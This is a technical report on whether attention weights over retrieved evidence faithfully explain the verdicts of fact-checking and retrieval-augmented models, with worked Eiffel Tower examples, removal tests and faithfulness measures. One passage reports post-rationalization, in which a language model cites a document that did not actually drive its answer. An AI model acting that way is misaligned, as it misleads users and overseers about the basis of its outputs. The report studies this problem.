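# Attention weights over retrieved knowledge as explanations: persuasiveness and faithfulness

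## How a classifier attends to retrieved knowledge

A knowledge-augmented classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input with the help of material from outside that input. In automated fact-checking, the best-known use, the input is a claim, the outside material comes from an encyclopedia, the web or a curated collection, and the label, or verdict, is something like "supported" or "refuted". Each retrieved item is called a knowledge piece and may be a sentence, a passage, a legal rule or an image. A search usually returns several pieces, some more useful than others, so many of these classifiers have an attention mechanism, which computes a number called an attention weight for each piece and multiplies the piece's contribution by it.

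Developers also use the weights to explain a classifier's verdicts. The weights are easy to read off, and they belong to pieces of text that people can understand, so a system can display the pieces with the highest weights as the reason for its verdict. Such an explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the decision, and persuasive if it leads people to accept the verdict. It can be persuasive without being faithful. Judging whether attention weights are faithful, persuasive or both requires knowing where in the computation they arise and what else affects the verdict.

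### From claim to verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into detecting claims that need checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim against that evidence. The attention weights discussed here arise in the last stage. They rank only the documents already retrieved, so a document that the search missed has no weight.

*Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019) surveys the many variants of attention and reduces them to one general scheme. The scheme applies to a claim and its knowledge pieces as follows.

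1. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the claim into a vector q.
2. A search component retrieves the pieces, and an encoder converts each piece i into two vectors: a key kᵢ, which serves for matching, and a value vᵢ, which carries the content onward. Many models use the same vector for both.
3. A scoring function takes q and kᵢ and returns a score sᵢ.
4. A distribution function turns the scores into attention weights aᵢ.
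5. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results: c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.
6. The model combines c with q, either by adding the two vectors or by concatenation (placing one behind the other), and a final layer converts the combination into a verdict.

The simplest scoring function is the inner product q·kᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) uses it and computes keys and values with two separately learned matrices. Other models use a small neural network instead, which helps when claims and pieces differ too much in form to compare directly. Whichever function is used, in a model with separate keys and values, a piece's weight depends on its key, while its effect on the verdict depends on its value. A piece can therefore match the claim well without carrying content that matters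 for the verdict.

Step 6 opens a second route to the verdict. Suppose that the model adds c and q, and that the final layer is linear, with a weight vector w and a constant b. Its output for "refuted", a number called the logit, is then

logit = w·(c + q) + b = Σᵢ aᵢ(w·vᵢ) + (w·q + b).

The sum on the right runs over the knowledge pieces. Each term is an attention weight times w·vᵢ, which is how strongly piece i pushes the verdict towards "refuted". The bracket depends only on the claim. It is a direct path from the input to the verdict that bypasses the pieces, and no attention weight measures it. Concatenation gives the same split, except that the final layer has separate weights for q and c. If the final stage has several non-linear layers, the contributions no longer simply add up, but the direct path remains.

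Direct paths from the input to the final layer are common. Sukhbaatar and colleagues added the two vectors, and so did Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021) in the simplest form of their model. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* describes that model, which stores pieces of plain-English knowledge alongside a language encoder. The fact-checker in *Explainable Fact-Checking Through Question Answering* (Yang, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues, 2021) has no direct path. It generates questions from a claim, answers each question once from the claim and once from the evidence, and weights the resulting answer pairs. Only the weighted sum of these pairs reaches the final layer. Half of every pair comes from the claim, so the claim still reaches that layer, but only after weighting.

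### Softmax and sigmoid weights

The choice of distribution function in step 4 changes what a weight means. The usual choice is softmax:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Softmax weights are all positive and sum to 1, so a larger weight on one piece leaves less for the others. The alternative is the sigmoid function, aᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)), which gives each piece a weight between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other pieces. Galassi and colleagues interpret a sigmoid weight as the probability that a piece is relevant, and a softmax weight as the probability that it is the most relevant one.

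The difference between softmax and sigmoid weights is clear when no retrieved piece is relevant. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so three pieces with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do three pieces with scores of −4, −5 and −6. A person who sees "0.665" beside a piece cannot tell whether it matched the claim well or only less badly than the others. Sigmoid weights for the second set would be 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, which in effect selects none of them. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) uses the sigmoid for this reason in a classifier of unfair contract clauses, where a clause may fit several legal rationales or none.

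Softmax weights sum to one, so near-duplicates also split the attention among themselves. *Explainable Fact-Checking Through Question Answering* gives the example of a claim that Lee MacPhail died at home at the age of 92, when the evidence gives his age as 95. Five of the ten generated questions ask for his age in much the same words. Their weights range from 12 to 21 percent and add up to 84 percent. Most of the attention therefore went to the disputed fact, but a display of only the top-weighted question would show a weight of 21 percent.

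Neither function yields a weight of exactly zero, so every retrieved piece contributes to c. Galassi and colleagues mention sparsemax, a variant that gives low-scoring items a weight of zero, for tasks in which many items are clearly irrelevant.

### A worked example

In this example, a model checks the false claim "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899" (it was completed in 1889). A search returns three pieces of knowledge, and the model uses softmax weights and a linear final layer. The model's numbers are invented.

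| Knowledge piece | Score | Attention weight | Push towards "refuted" | Weight × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3. Eiffel's company built the tower. | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct path | | | | −0.5 |

The last column adds up to a logit of 0.48. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.48)) = 0.62, so the model returns the correct verdict, "refuted".

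Piece 1 has the highest weight because its key matched the claim best, which can happen when a scoring function responds mainly to a shared subject. Its content has no bearing on the date, and its push is zero. Piece 2 accounts for all of the movement towards "refuted" with about a quarter of the attention. The direct path has a negative sign, so the claim alone tilts the model away from the verdict and towards "supported", perhaps because plainly worded claims about landmarks were mostly true in its training data.

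With sigmoid weights the same scores would give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, a logit of 2.42 and a probability of 0.92. The order of the pieces would stay as it is. (A model trained with sigmoid weights would of course learn different scores.)

A developer can turn the weights into an explanation with a few lines of code that sort the pieces by weight and print the first one or two beside the verdict. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a decision produced after the decision is made. The weights are part of the calculation, but the selection and display come afterwards, and they leave out two columns of the table and its last row. For the Eiffel Tower, a display of the top piece would show "refuted, because the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris." Most readers would notice that something is wrong. If piece 2 had the highest weight, the display would look sensible, but it would still not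 show how much of the verdict came from the direct path.

### How the weights became explanations

The practice grew out of memory networks, neural networks that store sentences in numbered slots and read from them to answer a question. An appendix to *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes the original version, which selects the highest-scoring sentence, uses it to help find a second, and composes an answer from the question and the selected sentences. Sentences that aren't selected contribute no content to the answer. To train this version, people had to mark the supporting sentences for each question.

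Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the outright selection with softmax weights, which let them train the whole network from questions and answers alone. Their network was moderately less accurate than the version with marked sentences, with a mean error of 12.6 percent against 6.7 percent when trained on 1,000 problems for each of 20 toy tasks. Every stored sentence now had some share in the answer, so there was no longer a clean list of the sentences used. The network also read its memory up to three times per question, so each sentence had up to three weights.

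The idea that a memory can explain an answer persisted after the change. In their work on contract clauses, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues write that if a network answers "the milk is in the kitchen" by retrieving two sentences about where Joe went and what he left behind, the list of retrieved sentences "constitutes, in a way, an explanation".

*DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early and influential fact-checking system that judges claims against articles from the web. For political claims from the website PolitiFact, Popat and colleagues sent each claim to a search engine and kept the 100-word snippet most similar to the claim from each of the top 30 results. DeClarE averages the word vectors of the claim, joins this average to the vector of each word in the snippet, and computes a softmax weight for each word. The values are the outputs of a recurrent network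 that reads the snippet forwards and backwards. DeClarE combines the weighted average of these values with two more vectors, one for the person or outlet that made the claim and one for the website that published the article. Two non-linear layers and an output layer turn these into a credibility score for the article, and the system averages the scores of all the articles to reach a verdict.

In DeClarE, the wording of the claim affects the verdict only through the attention weights, while the speaker's identity affects it directly. The weights rank words within each article, but all articles count equally in the final average, so the weights don't show a user which article determined the verdict.

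Popat and colleagues argued that attention improves accuracy and explains the model's decisions. They tested the first claim by adding attention to the plain model, which raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.83 to 0.85 on claims from the rumour-checking site Snopes and from 0.70 to 0.72 on PolitiFact claims. For the second, they wrote that the weights show what the system focuses on and how this affects its decisions, "making our model transparent to the end-users". They supported this with a table of four claims and snippets in which darker shading marks higher weights. In one, the senator Barbara Boxer asserts that a rival's plan would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare, and the shaded words include "barely true" and "sketchy evidence". The table is convincing because a person would pick out these words too, but it doesn't show what the verdict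 would have been if the weights had fallen elsewhere.

Later systems, such as the one in *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), followed the same pattern. It added Wikipedia descriptions of the people, places and organisations named in a news story, weighted the sentences of those descriptions by softmax, and concatenated the result with vectors for the story and readers' comments. After training, the researchers inspected the weights and found a good deal of attention on the first sentence of the descriptions. They reasoned that this sentence usually defines the entity and so helps the model. This explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to the weights after seeing them. The classifier also receives the story's vector directly, so it could reach a verdict without relying on the descriptions.

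In their survey *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) listed ten systems that give reasons for their verdicts, six of which rely on attention. They distinguished interpretability, which gives a specialist some means of analysing a model, from explainability, which provides a rationale, and noted that people without technical knowledge may not readily understand attention weights. In another survey, Guo and colleagues listed attention weights first among the usual strategies for justifying a verdict. They called only displaying the retrieved evidence "a rather weak baseline" because it does not show how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. In a third survey, Galassi and colleagues thought that attention could help to interpret a network in part, but conceded that it could not be considered a reliable means of explanation.

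### Separate and joint encoding

In the scheme above, the model encodes the claim and each piece separately, a design known in search as a bi-encoder. Its great advantage for explanation is that vᵢ depends only on piece i, so the weight aᵢ multiplies only that piece's content. Its drawback is that separate encoding misses fine-grained interactions between a query and a document (Izacard and Grave, 2020, *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*). A cross-encoder captures these interactions by reading both as one text.

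Today's language models work in the second way when a user puts the claim and the retrieved pieces in one prompt. Most are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head is an attention mechanism with its own queries, keys, values and weights. The layer updates each token's vector with a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, and a skip connection adds the token's previous vector back in.

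When the model reads the claim and the retrieved pieces together, it is harder to tie an attention weight on a piece to that piece's own content. If the Eiffel Tower claim and its three pieces are in one prompt, the vectors at the positions of piece 3 may already contain the date from piece 2 after a few layers, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones. A high weight on piece 3 in a late layer could then be a high weight on the date. The claim also has more direct paths to the prediction, because skip connections carry its vectors forward at every layer and its tokens attend to one another as well as to the pieces.

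Some designs fall in between. In Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that Izacard and Grave worked with, the first half reads the question together with one passage at a time, and the second half attends to all the passages at once. Each passage's representation therefore already includes information from the question when the second half attends to it.

A transformer also produces too many attention weights to show a reader. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses "source" for a part of the input, such as a sentence. For each head, it adds up the weights on all tokens of a source and averages this sum over the tokens of the answer. A model with L layers and H heads per layer therefore gives L × H numbers for every source. With 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" would have 1,024 attention weights,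 and someone would have to decide how to combine them into one number.

For each passage, Izacard and Grave averaged the attention scores before softmax over all tokens, layers and heads, and compared this with other rules such as taking the maximum. When they cut the number of passages from 100 to 10, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.2 to 42.9 percent if they chose the ten by the search engine's ranking, but only to 46.8 percent if they chose them by average attention score. This is evidence that the average can identify useful passages, but not that it can identify which passage drove a given answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that plain averaging over heads has proved unreliable for that second purpose.

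How token weights are combined into a passage score also affects the ranking. If two passages receive the same weight per token but one is five times as long, averaging the weights ranks them equally, while summing them gives the longer passage five times the score.

How well attention picks out the relevant passage also depends on the layer. *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination* (2023) took the 10% of input tokens with the highest attention scores and counted how many came from the gold passage, the one marked as correct. Among the layers examined, the share was largest in the decoder's second and third.

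Heads differ still more. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head in layer 19 puts its weight on the three distances that the answer mentions, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put theirs on seemingly unrelated words. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) finds that a small set of heads carries the attention from question to evidence in models that read page images. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) allows for heads that attend heavily to unimportant tokens such as "the" and "of". *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that the useful heads can change from query to query, so a fixed selection of good heads may not be enough.

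The Eiffel Tower example shows this effect on an explanation. Suppose one head has the weights from the table, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a second has 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The first head alone ranks the sentence about Paris highest, but the average of the two heads, 0.36, 0.57 and 0.07, ranks the date highest. The developer has changed only the rule for averaging, so the model and its verdict stay the same.

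Some current models provide attention weights for only some of their layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, eight layers compute ordinary attention, and the others use a linear form that needs less computation but exposes no comparable table of weights. *AnchorCredit* (2026) therefore averaged the weights over those eight layers alone. Its tests supported this average as a default for ranking which components a sentence of the model's reasoning relates to, but did not establish whether it is the best rule for other models or measures.

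## What makes an explanation faithful

Any rule for combining attention weights yields a ranking of the knowledge pieces, but the ranking explains a verdict only if it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

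The difficult part of the definition is "reasoning process". A classifier's calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions, with no separate record of its reasoning to check an explanation against. Researchers instead test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests.

### The assumptions behind the tests

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. By this standard, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Suppose a second model checks the Eiffel Tower claim with a weight of 0.245 on the sentence about Paris and 0.665 on the date, and the date's push is 1.47 instead of 4. Its logit is again 0.48. If the two models agreed like this on every claim, a display of the top-weighted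 piece would be unfaithful, because it would show the sentence about Paris for the first model and the date for the second. The assumption is open to doubt, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods.

The *prediction assumption* is that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is also similar. If changing "completed in 1899" to "finished in 1899" barely changes the model's output, the explanation should barely change either.

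The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that remove the highest-ranked parts and check whether the decision changes depend on this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on it, but do not endorse it. The assumption is false for any model with softmax weights, because each part's weight depends on the scores of all the others.

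Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Many studies had refuted a method of explanation by finding a case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. For example, attention weights might be faithful explanations of verdicts on dates but much less so of verdicts that combine several facts.

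*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines faithfulness in a way that allows for degrees. An explanation's scores are faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if they predict the effects of those interventions to within ξ. As a validity condition, the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful therefore has to state which interventions they tested and how much error they accepted.

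None of these views treats agreement with gold evidence as a test of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can match human annotations perfectly while the model relies on something the annotators did not mark.

### Retrieval, attention and the verdict

A number beside a piece of evidence could mean how well the piece matched the search, how strongly the model attended to it, or how much it contributed to the verdict. In the Eiffel Tower example, the sentence about Paris has the highest attention weight, 66.5%, but contributes nothing to the verdict "refuted". Readers who saw "66.5%" beside that sentence could easily mistake it for the sentence's share of the verdict.

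*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far search rankings differ from the language model's use of the retrieved documents when it writes an answer. The study paired two search models with three language models and supplied ten documents per question. It estimated a Shapley value for each document, which is the average change the document makes to the output when documents are added one by one in every possible order. The three documents with the highest values counted as used. By this measure, the language model made little use of the search model's top-ranked document in 16 percent of questions for the best combination of models and dataset, and in 77.5 percent for the worst. A search score is therefore poor evidence that a document influenced the answer.

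An attention weight comes from inside the model, but it has a similar limitation. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the weight describes a single point in the computation. They recommend methods that follow the whole path from input to output.

Whether a piece of evidence contributed to the verdict is a causal question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the retrieved document it points to both supports the statement and causally influenced it. This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's notion, which also covers wrong predictions. If a model refutes a true claim because it misread a passage, that passage explains the verdict without supporting it. The broader notion is more useful for finding out why a fact-checker went wrong.

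Wallat and colleagues also looked for post-rationalization, in which a model answers from stored knowledge and then finds a document to cite. They took short phrases, typically two to four tokens long, for which the language model Command R+ had cited one document, and appended them to another. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12 percent of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57 percent when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. They reasoned that a bare phrase supports nothing, so the model was probably matching words. The 57 percent figure is weaker evidence of this, because a relevant document may contain real support for the phrase. The test also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

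Some systems avoid part of the problem by selecting pieces of text and passing only those to the component that decides. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets and measures for testing explanations, treats such selections as faithful by construction. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that the content of the selected text may still not affect the decision. The selecting component could reach a decision by itself and signal it through its choice, for instance by picking text near the start for "refuted" and near the end for "supported".

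Researchers trained a classifier to guess each system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On two-way sentiment tasks, it was right 52 to 69 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The positions therefore carry some information about the decision, although this does not prove that the systems use it.

### Removal effects and related measures

The most direct test of whether a piece contributed to a verdict is to take the piece away. Let K be the full set of knowledge pieces, and let p(S) be the probability of the model's original verdict when it receives only the pieces in S. The removal effect of piece i is

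Δᵢ = p(K) − p(K without i).

The removal effect is positive if the piece made the verdict more probable and negative if it made the verdict less probable. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model recomputes softmax over the remaining pieces after each removal, so their weights add up to 1 again.

| Pieces the model receives | Weights | Logit | Probability of "refuted" | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
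| All three | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.48 | 0.62 | |
| Without 1 (Paris) | –, 0.731, 0.269 | 2.42 | 0.92 | −0.30 |
| Without 2 (the date) | 0.881, –, 0.119 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Without 3 (the company) | 0.731, 0.269, – | 0.58 | 0.64 | −0.02 |

Only removing piece 2 changes the verdict, from "refuted" to "supported". Piece 1 has the highest weight, but removing it raises the model's confidence, because most of the attention it received shifts to the date.

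DeYoung and colleagues use two measures for a whole set of cited items, E. They apply them to words, but the same formulas work for knowledge pieces:

comprehensiveness = p(K) − p(K without E)

sufficiency = p(K) − p(E).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the verdict's probability when the cited pieces are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the cited pieces are kept, so a low value is good, despite the name. Sufficiency can be negative if the verdict is more probable with the cited pieces alone than with the full input.

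| Cited pieces | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

Citing the date scores better than citing Paris on both measures. Citing the two together also scores well, although the sentence about Paris adds nothing, so a good score for a set of pieces does not show that every piece mattered.

To test a ranking of single words, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn, average the results, and compare them with the scores of random rankings. On claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, ranking by attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random rankings, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. By these measures, that classifier's attention weights were about as informative as chance. The classifier computes them over vectors that already mix information between words.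 LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered inputs, had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. It has an advantage here because it builds its explanations from the same kind of change that the measures test.

Another common measure is the rank correlation between attention weights and removal effects. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

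where n is the number of pieces and dᵢ is the difference between a piece's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example the weights put the pieces in the order 1, 2, 3 and the removal effects put them in the order 2, 3, 1. The rank differences are −2, 1 and 1, which gives ρ = −0.5.

If a researcher instead ignores the sign and ranks the effects by size, the order is 1, 2, 3 and ρ is 1. The same weights then look perfectly faithful because removing the sentence about Paris has the largest effect, even though that effect is in the wrong direction to explain "refuted". A reported correlation means little unless the researcher also states how they treated the sign.

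Rank correlation has another weakness when most pieces hardly matter. Randl and colleagues found that language models use documents in an almost all-or-nothing way: a few documents have high Shapley values, and the rest have similar low ones. If two of ten documents matter, the order of the other eight is mostly noise, but Spearman's formula still counts it. They proposed a measure that first separates the documents in use from the rest, then compares the two groups' average search scores. They tested it on prompts with the five best documents followed by five random ones, where they expected search scores and use to agree. Their measure ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across models and datasets, while Spearman's ranged from 0.30 to 0.65.

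### Ways of removing a piece

The removal effects in the table depend on recomputing the weights. A researcher could instead keep the original weights and set the removed piece's value vector to zero. Removing piece 1 then leaves the probability at 0.62, because its push was already zero. The effects of the three removals are 0, 0.24 and 0. If tied pieces share a rank, the correlation with the attention weights rises from −0.5 to 0.

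Replacing a piece with a blank placeholder gives yet another result. If the placeholder had a score of 0 and no push, replacing piece 1 with it would raise the probability to 0.86. In a real model, the placeholder's score comes from the trained network and may be high or low.

Deleting a retrieved piece and recomputing the weights shows what the model would have output if the search had missed that piece, which can happen in practice. Deleting the piece but keeping the other weights fixed isolates what passed through its value vector. However, without piece 1 the remaining weights add up to only 0.335, while softmax weights always add up to 1.

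This choice also affects which explanation counts as faithful. If the weights stay fixed, the products of weight and push in the example (0, 0.98 and 0) exactly predict the change in the logit. If the weights are recomputed, the products predict no change for piece 1, but the logit rises by 1.95. Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the products are faithful for the first set of interventions but unfaithful for the second if the tolerance is small.

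The choice of baseline, the content that replaces what the researcher removes, also affects published comparisons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the baseline. The paper examines why and calls the usual deletion and insertion measures unreliable in their current state.

For a classifier that consults retrieved pieces, deleting a piece and recomputing the weights seems the better default, since this matches what would happen if the search had not returned that piece. But it does not make the pieces' contributions independent. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, discuss the same problem for attention heads: if the effect of removing one head depends on whether another is present, the first head's importance comes from the combination and is not a fixed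 property of that head.

### Duplicate pieces

Removal effects are most misleading when two pieces contain the same information. Suppose a second copy of the date replaces piece 3, so the model receives the sentence about Paris and two identical sentences about 1889. Each copy has a weight of 0.212, and the probability of "refuted" is 0.77. Removing one copy lowers the probability to 0.64, and removing both lowers it to 0.38.

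Each copy therefore has a removal effect of only 0.13, and removing either one alone leaves the verdict unchanged. A researcher who tests one piece at a time would conclude that no piece is decisive. Yet removing both copies lowers the probability by 0.39, more than the two single effects combined, and reverses the verdict. Shapley values help somewhat because they also count the cases where the other copy is absent, which gives each copy a value of 0.28.

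In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed for an answer also appears outside the gold evidence in long documents with charts and tables. Such documents often repeat a chart's figures in the text or in a summary. In one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the test questions had a needed fact that was repeated in this way. In a second benchmark, where models choose from retrieved passages and images, 28 percent of questions had a candidate outside the gold evidence that supplied a required fact by itself. An AI model did the annotation. Two human reviewers rechecked a sample and found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true shares are probably higher.

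The researchers then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes and asked four models the questions again. They tested only facts with at least one copy elsewhere in the input, and counted only answers that had been correct without any boxes. When the gold evidence was covered, 76 to 94 percent of these answers were still correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when every annotated copy was covered too. By the usual test, the gold evidence would have seemed unnecessary for 41 to 56 percent of the answers, although they depended on the fact it contained. Boxes of the same size in random places changed only 4 to 10 percent of answers. The effect was large in all four models, but there were only 25 to 32 answers per model and the researchers had chosen inputs with copies in them, so the percentages do not describe documents in general.

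Yuan and colleagues conclude that removing one region shows whether it is necessary, while removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. This may not matter to a fact-checker when two sentences are identical, but it matters a good deal if one comes from an encyclopedia and the other from an anonymous post.

Removing copies together requires finding them first. A simple search for repeated numbers is unreliable because a number such as "41%" can appear with unrelated meanings. Yuan and colleagues instead had a model check whether each candidate region states the same fact. Covering the regions that passed this check closed 78 percent of the gap between covering the gold evidence alone and covering all annotated copies. However, the detector found only 55 percent of the pages with copies, below the target they had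 set beforehand.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Removing information can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Bastings and Filippova note that a probability may then drop because the input is unusual rather than because the information is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version of the objection incomplete. They argue that when a given trained model changes its output after a removal, the removal undoubtedly caused the change. Their concern is why the model responds as it does. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, the response depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random initialisation.

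One example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. The symbol never occurred in training, so the model never learned how to respond to it, yet every importance score depends on that response.

They propose training on reduced inputs as a remedy. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5 to 50 percent of its tokens. Across six text datasets, including FEVER, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to token removal. They also compared five ways of removing tokens. Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the additional training helped far more than the choice of removal method.

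This remedy has a drawback for fact-checking. If a training example loses the sentence that refutes a claim but keeps the label "refuted", the model learns to reach that verdict without the evidence, which strengthens the direct path. Changing the label to "not enough information" would avoid this, but only in systems that include that verdict. ERASER's version of FEVER contains only supported and refuted claims, so training on it rarely teaches a model what to do when the evidence is missing, as it is in a removal test.

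The objection is weaker for whole pieces than for single words. Deleting one of five retrieved passages leaves four intact passages, and if searches during training returned varying numbers of passages, the model will have seen such inputs. Developers can ensure this by varying the number of pieces during training. Such a model would also come closer to meeting the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

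An explanation may do poorly on a faithfulness test because the test is flawed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of explanations for features inside a language model, notes that a rank correlation near zero could mean either that the explanations are unfaithful or that the test cannot detect faithfulness. To distinguish these cases, its protocol deletes the only positive or negative word in a sentence. The direction in which the model's output should move is known in advance, so the protocol can check whether the test detects it.

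A similar check for automated fact-checkers could use claims for which only one piece of retrieved evidence contains the disputed date. Claims about an invented building would be better than claims about the Eiffel Tower, because a language model may have learned the tower's date in training and give the same verdict after that piece is removed.

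## What makes an explanation persuasive

An explanation's persuasiveness depends on its reader, while its faithfulness can be tested against the model alone. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished explanations that describe a model as closely as possible from explanations that suit the people who use it.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

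Herman calls an explanation method *descriptive* if its explanations are as faithful to the model as possible in the chosen format, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. A *persuasive* method gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts even simplification as persuasive, and gives the example of a researcher who cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it.

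By this definition, nearly every display of attention weights is partly persuasive. A descriptive explanation of the Eiffel Tower verdict would list all three knowledge pieces with their weights and pushes, along with the −0.5 from the direct path. A developer who shows only the top piece makes the explanation shorter but less faithful.

People make the same trade-off in conversation. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, note that people usually explain something by picking one or two causes and leaving out the rest. They also looked for human habits of explanation in 200 answers by GPT-4, an older language model. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers, and 86 of those explanations contained illustrations such as examples. An illustration can help a reader even if it played no part in producing the answer.

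Herman uses "persuasive" to describe how someone builds an explanation, whereas this report has so far used it to mean that people accept the verdict. A developer can simplify an explanation for readers and still fail to convince them.

Herman was mainly concerned with how researchers evaluate explanations. Users understand and trust a model more when it matches their expectations, so researchers who judge explanations by human approval alone will reward agreement with those expectations, including mistaken ones. For instance, readers who overrate a famous newspaper may prefer an explanation that cites it, even when the model relied on another source. The bias can also grow over time, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score well. Herman did not test this argument in an experiment.

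Herman proposed two remedies. One is to work in two steps: produce a descriptive explanation first and measure its fidelity, then adapt it for readers. Anyone can then compare the two versions and see what the adaptation cost. The other is to add the user's expectations openly to the quantity that the explanation method minimises, as the term

C Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)².

Here uᵢ is the output the user expects for input i, eᵢ is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. A larger C brings the explanation closer to the user's beliefs. Herman concedes that information about what users know is expensive to collect and always incomplete. The two-step method suits attention displays better because a developer can test the full ranking with removal effects before deciding how many pieces to show.

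### Four measures of persuasion

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg equate plausibility with persuasiveness and say an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the prediction is correct. They add that researchers usually measure persuasiveness by comparing a model's highlights with human ones or by asking people for their opinion. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) use "persuasibility" to mean how useful an explanation is to people, which they measure by satisfaction or comprehension.

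These definitions combine at least four quantities. All four can rise while the model's reasoning stays the same.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | A change that can raise it without changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold evidence | Compare the top-weighted pieces with those that annotators marked as right | Average the weights over different heads |
| Rated plausibility | Ask people how sensible the explanation looks | Leave out pieces that look irrelevant |
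| Acceptance of the verdict | Count how often people adopt the verdict with and without the explanation | Add a fluent justification |
| Stated trust | Ask people how far they trust the system | Improve the wording or layout |

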